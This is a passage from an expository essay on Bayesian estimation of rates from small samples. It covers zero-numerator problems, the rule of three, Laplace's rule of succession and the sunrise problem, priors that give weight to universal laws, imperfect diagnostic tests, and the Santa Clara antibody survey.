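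A set of priors with a fixed prior count doesn't detect conflict between the prior and the data either. The width of Walley's range is s/(n + s), which is 0.091 for 20 patients however many of them are positive. To get a warning, the doctors would have to let the prior count vary too. Suppose they keep the prior mean at 0.10 but allow any count from 20 to 200. With 3 positives in 20, the posterior mean lies between 0.105 and 0.125. With 15 positives, it lies between 0.159 and 0.425, a wide range because the answer now depends heavily on how much they trust their earlier information.

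The biggest drawback of using a range of priors is that it may not settle a decision. Suppose the clinic should order extra treatment if the next patient's probability of infection is above 0.20. A single prior gives a definite answer, though it may be wrong. Walley's range of 0.136 to 0.227 includes 0.20, so the doctors need either data from more patients or another rule for choosing between the priors.

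## When every trial so far has gone the same way

With 3 positives in 20 patients, the default priors gave fairly similar estimates. If all 20 patients test negative instead, the observed proportion is 0, but 20 negative tests don't show that nobody in the population is infected. The prior now strongly affects how far above 0 the estimate should be.

### No positives in 20

The Wald interval is useless here, because a proportion of 0 has an estimated standard error of 0 and the interval shrinks to a point. The exact method still works. At a rate of θ, 20 negatives in a row have a probability of (1 − θ)^20, and the exact 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

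1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The popular "rule of three" approximates the exact 95% upper limit as 3/n. When θ is small, (1 − θ)^n is close to e^(−nθ), which equals 0.05 when nθ is 2.996. For 20 patients the rule gives 0.150, which is a little too high. For 100 patients it gives 0.0300, and the exact method gives 0.0295. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only for more than 30 patients.

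With a uniform prior, 20 negative patients give a Beta(1, 21) posterior, so the probability that θ exceeds t is (1 − t)^21. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 0.133. This equals the exact limit for 21 negative patients, so the uniform prior lowers the limit as much as one more negative patient would.

| Method | Estimate of θ | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observed proportion, rule of three | 0 | 0.150 |
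| Observed proportion, exact limit | 0 | 0.139 |
| Uniform prior | 0.045 | 0.133 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Beta(0.001, 0.001), close to the Haldane prior | 0.00005 | about 10^−24 |
| The doctors' Beta(2, 18) | 0.050 | 0.116 |

The Haldane prior has no proper posterior here, and a proper prior close to it produces an absurdly low limit. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give sensible-looking answers, but the uniform estimate is nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate. With no successes in the data, the numerator of the estimate is α alone, so after n negatives the two estimates are 1/(n + 2) and 0.5/(n + 1). Their ratio approaches 2 as more patients test negative.

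The doctors' prior had a mean of only 0.10 before the data, compared with 0.50 for the uniform prior, but it gives the highest estimate in the table because its prior count is 20 and the uniform prior's is 2. Beta(2, 18) also has a density of zero at θ = 0, so it suits doctors who are sure that the infection is present at some level.

D'Agostini explains the problem through the likelihood, (1 − θ)^n. For 20 patients it is 0.98 at θ = 0.001 and 0.99998 at θ = 0.000001, so 20 negatives barely help distinguish those two rates. The data rule out high rates, but how the probability is divided among the low ones depends on the prior. D'Agostini suggests that researchers looking for something very rare report the rate at which the likelihood starts to fall, and describe it as a limit on what the experiment could detect rather than as a 95% limit.

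Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that few of the common default priors agree with the rule of three. They also warn against treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. Suppose a large sample with no events is followed by another of the same size. Under a uniform prior, the probability of no events in the second sample is about 1/2, of one event 1/4, of two 1/8, and so on. The probability of more than three is about 1/16, or 6%, so 3 falls slightly short of a 95% limit.

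### Using what is already known

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that real prior knowledge matters most when an event has not yet occurred in any trial. In one of their examples, a standard medical imaging contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the old agent's risk, which seems far too pessimistic for a similar product.

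One suggested prior for the new agent's risk of a reaction has a mean of 0.0015, the old agent's risk, and gives a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.0075. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both conditions. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.00022, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.0011.

I doubt that many radiologists would accept this prior if they saw all of it. Half of its probability lies below a risk of about 1.4 in a billion, so it fails D'Agostini's test of an even bet at the median. The data also don't justify cutting the estimate to a seventh of its former value. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. A Beta(1, 666) prior has the same mean, and the same patients would lower its estimate only to 0.0012. When α comes out far below 1, a prior can be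 implausible even if its mean and upper limit are plausible.

In their other example, Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. To find the probability that Casey had the disorder, the family also needed the false positive rate, but there had been no false positives before her test.

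| False-positive rate | Probability that Casey has the disorder |
|---|---|
| 0, the observed proportion | 1 |
| 3/13,000, the rule of three | 0.017 |
| 1/14,000, the posterior mean from a Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.053 |

(The article prints 0.018 for the second figure.) Researchers often report an upper limit to be cautious. Here, a high false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, so using the upper limit may give false reassurance. Winkler and colleagues used the posterior mean, because the probability of a false positive for one baby is the average of θ. Their answer still depends on α. A Beta(0.5, 999.5) prior, which is hard to distinguish from theirs in words, would have given Casey a probability of 0.10.

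### Will the sun rise tomorrow?

The opposite of 0 successes in 20 trials is a series in which every trial has succeeded, and the standard example is the sunrise. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous. Richard Price disagreed, and showed how to calculate the probability in the appendix to Bayes's essay.

Price imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will come back. The first appearance shows only that such a thing can happen. After one return, the odds are 3 to 1 "for some probability" of another. After a million returns, Price put the odds at 2^1,000,000 to 1. (As Zabell notes, the exact figure is 2^1,000,001 − 1 to 1.)

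These are not odds that the sun will rise. They are odds that θ is above one half, so that a sunrise is more likely than not. With a flat prior, n successes in a row give

P(θ > 1/2) = 1 − (1/2)^(n + 1)

After 10 successes and no failures, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.9995 that the success rate is above one half, while the probability of an eleventh success is 11/12, or 0.917. The French naturalist Buffon copied Price's sunrise story almost word for word in 1777, without credit, and gave the odds as 2^2,189,999 to 1 for an earth 6,000 years old.

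Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, for which the rule of succession gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Critics have mocked this figure ever since, often leaving out his next sentence, in which he said that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it. The calculation uses only the record of past sunrises. Price had likewise cautioned that his own deductions supposed "a previous total ignorance of nature".

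Other critics rejected the comparison with games of chance altogether. Prevost and L'Huilier, who had worked out the rule for a finite urn, wrote in 1799 that even a child or an animal expects the sun to return, without calculating anything. They thought this expectation came from a different mental faculty than the one that estimates fractions. They may be right about the psychology, but that doesn't tell us how strong the expectation should be.

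A better objection is that sunrises are not exchangeable, because anything that prevented one would probably prevent the next. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, treated the rule's answers as "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise.

### Why a law gets probability zero

Laplace's rule makes the next success very probable, but the claim that every trial will succeed is stronger. Philosophers call such a claim a universal generalisation, and here we call it the law. If the trials are independent given θ, the law holds only if θ is exactly 1.

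Every beta prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, because a single point has no area under the density. This is true even of the Jeffreys prior, whose density is infinite there, because the area between 1 − ε and 1 still shrinks to zero as ε does. Updating multiplies the density by the likelihood, so no number of successes can give that point a positive probability.

The same thing shows up in predictions. Under a uniform prior, after n successes,

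P(the next m trials all succeed) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the next 11 trials all succeed, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.69. Under both priors, the probability that the next m trials all succeed approaches zero as m grows.

Using a finite population doesn't remove the difficulty, as C. D. Broad found for the urn in which every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely. Before any draws, the probability that all N are black is 1/(N + 1), and the probability that the first n are black is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

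P(all N black | first n black) = (n + 1) / (N + 1)

If 20 people from a population of 10,000 are tested and all are negative, the probability that nobody in the population has the infection is 21/10,001, or about 0.2%. Zabell derives the formula for this probability early in his paper but later misprints its denominator as N + 2 instead of N + 1. De Morgan had already worked out that after 100 successes, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 trials all succeeding.

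In 1918 many philosophers saw this as a serious setback for attempts to base induction on probability, but the figure is low because of the prior. Treating all N + 1 totals as equally likely gives "all black" a starting probability of 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 10,001 for the population above. A hypothesis that starts so low can't become probable until the sample covers a large part of the population.

### Accepting the result

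One response, which Zabell calls stonewalling, is to accept that no amount of evidence makes a law covering unlimited cases probable. Price and Laplace both took this position in their early work, and De Morgan wrote that "No finite experience whatsoever" could justify a claim about all time to come.

This position is reasonable for the clinic, because doctors who have tested 20 people from a country of millions should not think it likely that the country has no cases. It is harder to defend for the sun. Keynes cited a German philosopher's calculation that, after 5,000 years of daily sunrises, the probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years is no more than 2/3. The formula above gives 0.56. Few people would think 0.56 is the right degree of confidence, even if they knew nothing of astronomy beyond the record of past sunrises.

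The response is also weak in principle, because giving the law a probability of zero amounts to being certain, before any trials, that there will be an exception. Someone who is merely unsure about the law should give it some positive probability.

### Giving the law some of the prior

In 1919, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed keeping a continuous prior for the values between 0 and 1 and adding lumps of probability at 0 and 1. J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version in 1932, in the same paper as his primrose example. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) sets it out in a simple form.

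Give the law a prior probability of 1/2, and spread the other 1/2 uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1. If the law is true, n successes in a row have a probability of 1. If it is false, their probability is the average of θ^n over the uniform prior, which is 1/(n + 1). Bayes's rule then gives

P(law | n successes) = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2) × 1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same expression as Laplace's rule of succession, but here it gives the probability that every trial will succeed, not just the next one.

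The next trial can succeed in two ways. Either the law is true and success is certain, or the law is false and Laplace's rule applies:

P(next success | n successes) = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × 1 + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = (n + 1)(n + 3) / (n + 2)²

After 10 successes, the law has a probability of 11/12, or 0.917, and the next success has a probability of 143/144, or 0.993. After n successes, the chance of an exception on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule, so it falls much faster as n grows. Haldane thought this a more reasonable measure of how far we can trust an induction.

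A single failure reduces the probability of the law to zero, and from then on the predictions are the same as under the uniform prior.

The answers depend on how much probability the prior assigns to the law and how it spreads the rest. The table shows results for several priors after 10 successes.

| Prior | The law | Next success | Next 11 all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.917 | 0.50 |
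| 1% on θ = 1, the rest uniform | 0.10 | 0.925 | 0.55 |
| 1/4 on θ = 1, 1/4 on θ = 0, the rest uniform | 0.846 | 0.987 | 0.92 |
| 1/2 on θ = 1, the rest uniform | 0.917 | 0.993 | 0.96 |

Haldane also gave a formula for any starting probability p, but with a mistake in it. The correct chance of an exception on the next trial is

(1 − p) / [(n + 2)(np + 1)]

Haldane's version has 1 in place of 1 − p. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this version would allow an exception even when p = 1 and the law is certain.

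The clinic can use the same method when every test is negative. Suppose the doctors think there is a 20% chance that the infection has never reached their region, so that θ is exactly 0. If they spread the other 80% uniformly, 20 negatives raise that probability to 0.84. If they use Beta(2, 18) for the other 80%, it rises only to 0.52. The difference arises because 20 negatives have a probability of 0.23 under Beta(2, 18) but only 0.05 under the uniform prior, so they are weaker evidence against the Beta(2, 18) alternative. A uniform alternative exaggerates the support for a law such as θ = 0, because it includes many rates that nobody took seriously and that a few trials can rule out.

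This is a reason to be careful with the high probabilities that the half-and-half prior produces. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate it with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, so the formula would put the probability that any exception exists at about 1 in 2 × 10^18. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the computers checked the smallest numbers first, and those are not a random sample of even numbers.

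Another objection is that the prior was chosen to produce the desired answer. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, writes that the lump at θ = 1 "solves the arithmetic but not the logic", since the data cannot determine its size. That is true, but the data can't determine that the lump should be zero either. The uniform prior also makes a choice about the law, and a more extreme one, because it gives θ = 1 zero probability.

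Costa also criticises a rival approach that replaces the probability of the law with a measure called confidence. Confidence in the law is 1 after an unbroken run of successes and drops to 0 at the first failure. By the formula Costa gives, a single success is enough for full confidence. The measure may be useful as a rule for acting on a hypothesis until something contradicts it, but its value is the same after one sunrise as after a million.

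If θ is only a long-run proportion, it can equal 1 even though the law is false. A series with ten mixed results at the start and only successes afterwards has a long-run proportion of 1, and so does a series with infinitely many failures if they become rare enough. To express belief in the law itself, we have to give positive probability to the one sequence that consists entirely of successes.

Critics pointed out that Carnap's inductive methods, like the beta priors, gave zero probability to the law that every trial in an endless series goes the same way. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers relaxed Johnson's postulate so that a prediction could also depend on how many kinds of result had appeared so far. With this change, the law that only one kind of result ever occurs can have a positive probability as long as no second kind has appeared.

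### A possibilistic alternative

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, propose doing without a prior. They object that the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance but give different answers. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.917 for θ and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.955. The uniform prior pulls the estimate towards 1/2 and the Jeffreys prior pulls it towards the ends of the range, and they see no compelling reason to choose either. They also reject the observed proportion of 1 as an estimate, because no finite number of trials can show that success is certain.

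Instead of a probability, they give each value of θ a "possibility" between 0 and 1. This is a p-value, the probability, if θ were the true rate, of a result that fits θ no better than the actual one does. The fit is the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any rate for the same result. For example, if θ = 0.9 and all 10 trials succeed, 8 or 9 successes would have fit better than 10, and 7 or fewer would have fit worse. The possibility of 0.9 is therefore the probability of 10 successes plus that of 7 or fewer, or 0.349 + 0.070 = 0.42.

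The possibility of a range is the highest possibility of any value in it. For θ between 0.7 and 0.9 it is 0.42, while the probability under a uniform prior is 0.29. The values with a possibility above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1 and form a 95% confidence set, with coverage guaranteed for every θ. To get a single estimate, Martin and colleagues choose the number that minimizes the worst-case expected squared error consistent with the possibilities. For 10 successes in 10 trials, this estimate lies between the estimates from the two priors.

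The method has drawbacks. Possibilities don't add up like probabilities. A claim and its opposite can both have a possibility of 1, so the method also needs a second number, called support. The support for a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. For example, the range from 0.7 to 0.9 has no support, because rates outside it fit the data perfectly well. The possibilities also depend on results that did not occur, so the stopping plan matters, as it does for other p-values. The estimate has no simple formula. The method also assumes that nothing is known in advance, so the clinic's doctors could not use their experience, although researchers are working on ways to include such knowledge.

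It doesn't support the law either. After 10 successes, every rate from about 0.963 upwards has a possibility of 1. (The paper starts this range at 0.9, but a rate of 0.9 has a possibility of only 0.42.) More successes narrow the range, but it always includes rates below 1. So the law remains fully possible but has no support, however long the run of successes.

Martin and colleagues also revive an objection by Karl Popper. If two hypotheses both predict the evidence with certainty, the evidence can't change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Someone who looks at swans only in Raleigh can never learn which is right. Popper called this result "shattering". The result seems to me to reflect the limits of the evidence and not a defect in the calculation, because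 the remedy is to look at swans somewhere else. But it shows that the half-and-half prior gets some of its power from leaving out rival hypotheses such as "every trial succeeds until next Tuesday".

### What counts as one trial?

Unlike with patients, someone has to decide what counts as a trial when events happen over time, as earthquakes and accidents do. Suppose a factory has run for two years without an accident, and the manager wants the probability of at least one in the next year. If each year is a trial, there have been 0 events in 2 trials, and Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, gives 1/4.

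With monthly trials, there have been no accidents in 24 trials. The probability of 12 more months without an accident is 25/37, so the probability of at least one accident in that time is 12/37, or about 32%. With k trials a year, the probability of an accident in the next year is k/(3k + 1), which approaches 1/3 as the trials become shorter.

The two cases have different priors, even though the record is the same. A uniform prior on the yearly chance gives a 50% probability of an accident in the first year, while a uniform prior on the monthly chance gives 12/13, or 92%. Fisher's objection to flat priors applies here too, with the length of a trial in place of the scale for θ.

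Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove the trials and work with a rate λ (lambda), the average number of events per year. They assume that events occur independently at this constant rate, which makes the probability of no events in t years e^(−λt). For the prior they choose a density proportional to 1/λ, which keeps its form if we switch from years to months. After S events in T years, this gives

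P(no events in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

With no events, the formula gives a probability of 1 that nothing will ever happen. The prior has failed in the same way as the Haldane prior. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event and recommend

P(no events in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

For the factory this is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so the probability of an accident is 1/3. Laplace's rule approaches the same value as the trials become shorter. The two agree because adding the event makes the prior for λ flat, and a uniform prior on the chance per trial also becomes flat in λ when trials are very short.

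If the observation period starts with an event because the records start there, the article leaves that event out of the count. Its example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, where the last three were in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Counting from the 2010 earthquake gives two events in about 12 years. The article's calculation omits the imaginary event that it elsewhere recommends including, and gives a 38% chance of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years. Including the imaginary event gives 23%, close to the 24% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials.

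The formula no longer depends on whether we count in years or months, but the same is true for any prior proportional to a power of λ. For example, starting with half an imaginary event instead of a whole one gives the factory an 18% chance of an accident instead of 33%, in either unit. The two answers differ because of the choice of α, as did the answers from the Jeffreys and uniform priors for 0 positives in 20.

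Another solution, which Sevilla and Erdil credit to Jonas Moss, is to pick the most natural unit of time, put a uniform prior on the chance of no accident in that unit, and convert the prior for other units. If the yearly chance of no accident is uniform, the monthly chance has a Beta(12, 1) distribution. After 24 months without an accident, this becomes Beta(36, 1), and the probability of another 12 months without one is 36/48. The probability of an accident in the next year is therefore 25% whether we count in months or years, but this figure depends on choosing the year as the natural unit.

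All these rules do badly when the record is short compared with the period being forecast. After one day without an accident, the time-invariant rule gives a 99.7% chance of at least one in the next year. The manager would do better to start from the accident rate at similar factories, as Tom Davidson recommends for forecasts of this kind. If about 1 in 50 similar factories has an accident in its first year, a Beta(1, 49) prior for the yearly chance matches that rate. After two years without an accident, the probability for the third year is 1/52, or about 2%.

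## When the counts do not fit the model

Two years without an accident is good evidence about a factory only if the factory records its accidents. The clinic's 3 positives and 17 negatives need the same scrutiny. Adding 1 to α for each positive and 1 to β for each negative is the right update only if:

- every patient who tests positive is infected, and every patient who tests negative is not
- negative results are as likely to enter the record as positive ones
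- the patients are exchangeable
- the base rate θ stays the same while the results come in

When one of these conditions fails, the posterior usually still looks normal. It is a smooth curve that narrows with more data, but sometimes around the wrong value. The clinic can't detect wrong results or missing negatives from the counts. It may be able to detect clustering and drift, but only if it also records each patient's family and test date.

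### Tests that make mistakes

So far the clinic's test has been perfect. Real tests make errors in both directions. A test's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that an infected person tests positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the probability that an uninfected person tests negative. A positive result can come from an infected person or from an uninfected one, so the probability that a random patient tests positive is

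q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the apparent rate is q = 0.1 + 0.8θ, which runs from 0.10 when nobody is infected to 0.90 when everybody is. Even with nobody infected, the clinic would have a 32% chance of getting 3 or more positives among 20 patients.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. Collecting the terms in θ gives q = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

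θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the clinic, q is about 3/20, so the corrected estimate is 0.05/0.8, or 0.0625. Dividing by 0.8 also raises the standard error from 0.080 to 0.100. If sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, infected and uninfected people are equally likely to test positive, so the denominator is zero and the results carry no information about θ.

One positive among 20 would give an estimate of −0.0625. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, treat an estimate below 0 as a sign that the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed rate, and advise leaving those error rates out of a sensitivity analysis. That advice is sensible for a large study but too strict for 20 patients, because if nobody were infected and the specificity were 0.9, the clinic would have a 39% chance of seeing at most one positive.

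Researchers rarely know the error rates exactly. They usually estimate them by trying the test on people whose status they already know. With m known positives and r known negatives, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + Se(1 − Se)θ²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − θ)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Only the first term shrinks as the survey gets larger. Edwards and colleagues apply this to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, the test gave the right result for 208 of 221 people with HIV and 31 of 32 people without it. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having tried the test on only 32 people without HIV, so testing thousands more women in the survey would barely have improved the estimate.

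### A beta prior with an imperfect test

Bayes's rule handles test errors without producing negative rates. The likelihood of x positives and n − x negatives now contains the chance of each test result instead of θ and 1 − θ, so the posterior is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1) × [Se θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)]^x × [(1 − Se)θ + Sp(1 − θ)]^(n − x)

This is not a beta density, but multiplying out the two square brackets gives a sum of terms of the form c_k θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k), where k is the number of patients who are actually infected. The coefficient c_k is the sum of the probabilities of the observed test results over every way of choosing which k patients are infected. The posterior is therefore a mixture of the n + 1 distributions Beta(α + k, β + n − k), for k from 0 to n, with weights proportional to c_k B(α + k, β + n − k).

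With the Beta(2, 18) prior and both error rates at 10%, the clinic's 3 positives in 20 give:

| Patients actually infected | Probability | Distribution for θ in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | Beta(2, 38) |
| 1 | 0.33 | Beta(3, 37) |
| 2 | 0.28 | Beta(4, 36) |
| 3 | 0.14 | Beta(5, 35) |
| 4 or more | 0.03 | Beta(6, 34) and beyond |

The posterior mean is 0.086, which is lower than both the 0.125 a perfect test would give and the prior mean of 0.10. At a base rate of 0.10, this test should produce 3.6 positives in 20 on average, so 3 positives are slightly fewer than the doctors expected.

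Viana, Ramakrishnan and Levy (1993) point out in *Bayesian-Analysis of Prevalence from the Results of Small Screening Samples* that these mixtures are conjugate. The doctors can therefore keep updating and predicting future cases as before, but they now have to track 21 weights instead of two counts.

A positive result proves that θ is not zero only if the test never gives false positives. D'Agostini works through a similar problem, in which a marksman scores 7 hits in 10 shots but someone else may have fired at the same target by mistake. Once stray hits are possible, the likelihood levels off near zero instead of falling to it, and in this example the data give essentially no information about rates below 0.01. Whole trials can be spurious too, as when D'Agostini estimates the share of blue galaxies in a cluster and some of the galaxies in view belong to the background. If the clinic expected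 5 of its 20 patients to be visitors from a region with a 40% infection rate, it would subtract 2 expected positives and 5 expected patients, leaving 1 positive in 15 patients. Small samples need the full calculation here as well, because subtraction can again give a negative rate.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting the sample to match the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count. Their estimate also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated from areas with outbreaks.

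If the test's specificity was 98.5%, false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. In the trials that Bendavid and colleagues first relied on, the test was negative for 399 of 401 people without antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 people with them. Two errors in 401 is a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be two or three times that.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. They gave the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity uniform priors and updated all three together on the survey and the trials. The 95% interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) later reran the same model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got an interval of 0.09% to 1.84%.

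Bendavid and colleagues then revised their paper to include more trials, bringing the total to 13 for specificity and 3 for sensitivity. They pooled the results as if the error rates were the same in every trial, which is hard to believe given the counts Gelman and Vehtari list. In the four worst specificity trials, the test wrongly flagged 11 of 341 people, or 3.2%. In the other nine, it flagged 5 of 2,983, or 0.17%. Picking out the worst four exaggerates the contrast, but a gap that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

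Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the error rates vary between trials, and put a prior on how much they vary.

| Analysis | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|
| Bendavid and colleagues, first version, adjusted to the county's population | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, first trials, constant error rates | 0 to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, more trials, error rates vary, weak prior on the variation | 0 to 16% |
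| Gelman and Carpenter, more trials, error rates vary, stronger prior on the variation | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The upper limit is 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because three trials, with sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%, give little information about how far sensitivity can vary. If the test had detected only a tenth of infections in Santa Clara, a prevalence of 15% would have produced 1.5% positives. Gelman and Carpenter didn't believe the test was that bad, so they used a stronger prior, which kept the sensitivities closer together.

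One could fairly object that this looks like adjusting the prior until the answer seems reasonable. They reply that pooling the trials also relies on a prior, because it assumes with certainty that the error rates don't vary at all. That assumption is stronger than theirs and conflicts with the data.

The final version of the study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), puts the specificity at 99.5%, with an interval from 99.2% to 99.7%. It estimates a prevalence of 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) before adjusting the sample to match the county and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.2%) after. Those lower limits are reliable only if the narrow interval for specificity is. The data fit both a rate near zero and the original claims, so they are weak evidence that infections outnumbered reported cases by 50 to 1. Gelman and Carpenter don't argue that the infection rate was zero or that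 the original estimate was necessarily wrong.

### What a positive test means for one patient

The next patient may care more about their own diagnosis than about the base rate θ. Suppose the clinic's original 20 results came from a perfect laboratory test, so the doctors have a Beta(5, 35) distribution for θ. They give this patient a quick test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 each, and it comes back positive.

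If θ were known, Bayes's rule would give

P(infected | positive, θ) = 0.9θ / [0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ)]

Since θ is uncertain, the doctors can simply put in its mean, 0.125:

0.9 × 0.125 / (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875) = 0.1125 / 0.2 = 0.5625

This works because the numerator, the probability of being infected and testing positive, is proportional to θ, and the denominator is a straight-line function of θ. Averaging each over the doctors' distribution therefore requires only its mean.

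A tempting alternative is to calculate the diagnosis for every possible θ and average the answers over Beta(5, 35). That gives 0.539, which is wrong. The easiest way to see why is to suppose that θ is either 0.05 or 0.20, with equal probability, so that its mean is still 0.125. Imagine testing 1,000 people in a region of each type:

| Base rate | Positive tests | Infected among the positives | Share infected |
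|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 140 | 45 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 260 | 180 | 0.69 |
| Both regions | 400 | 225 | 0.5625 |

A person who has tested positive is more likely to come from the region with the higher rate, because that region produces 260 of the 400 positives. The positive result is therefore evidence about θ as well as about the patient. The plain average of 0.32 and 0.69, which is 0.51, ignores this and gives the higher-rate region too little weight.

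For the clinic, the updated distribution for θ is a mixture. With probability 0.5625 the patient is infected and θ has a Beta(6, 35) distribution, and with probability 0.4375 the result is a false positive and θ has a Beta(5, 36) distribution. The mean of θ rises from 0.125 to 0.136. Averaging the patient's probability of infection over this mixture gives exactly 0.5625.

Winkler and Smith (2004), in *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, found the mistaken average in published methods. Several readers had urged them to use it for Casey Smith, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, and it would have given her a 14% chance of having the disorder instead of 5%. The error is in the other direction here because the uncertain quantity is the false-positive rate. If that rate is almost zero, a positive result is nearly conclusive, and those cases pull the average up. But false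 positives would then be very rare, so a positive result for such a rare disorder is itself evidence for a higher rate.

Using the mean of each quantity gives an exact result only if the doctors' uncertainty about the base rate is independent of their uncertainty about the error rates. The two may not be independent if both estimates came from the same study.

The same mistake affects another analysis of the Santa Clara survey. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, finds that the posterior for prevalence has a second peak at zero. Baxter calculates the posterior for each possible pair of error rates, then averages these posteriors, weighting the pairs using only the test results from 401 known negatives and 122 known positives. But the survey is also evidence about the error rates. A false-positive rate of 2% would have produced about 67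 false positives in 3,330 tests, so the total of 50 positives makes rates that high less credible. Baxter's average doesn't reduce the weight of these high rates, which produce the peak at zero. Gelman and Carpenter update prevalence and the error rates together on the same data and get a single peak.

Winkler and Smith also discuss a patient who has a 68% chance of a disease after a positive test and asks for a 95% interval around that figure. An earlier paper had put the interval at 43% to 89%. As with the specialist's 10% for gastric cancer, the interval matters only if someone could learn more before the patient decides. Such an interval can cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, as *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports for Santa Clara.

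### When negatives go missing

Suppose doctors report positive tests for an infection to a registry, but nobody reports negative ones. If the registry receives 3 positives, they could have come from 3 tests or from 3,000. Every entry would be positive whatever the base rate θ was, so we can't estimate θ from the count without some idea of how many people took the test.

Updating without checking whether the counts fit the model still gives an answer. Starting from Beta(2, 18), 3 positives and no negatives give a mean of 5/23, or about 0.22. After 100 positives with no negatives, the mean is 102/120, or 0.85, and the curve is narrow.

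Partial recording is harder to notice. Suppose every positive enters the record but only one negative in five does. The clinic's 17 negatives shrink to 3.4 on average, and the apparent rate is 3/6.4, or 47%. In general,

recorded odds = true odds × (share of positives recorded / share of negatives recorded)

so odds of 3 to 17 become 15 to 17. More data makes this worse, in a sense. With 20,000 patients the apparent rate would still be 47%, but its standard error would be only 0.006.

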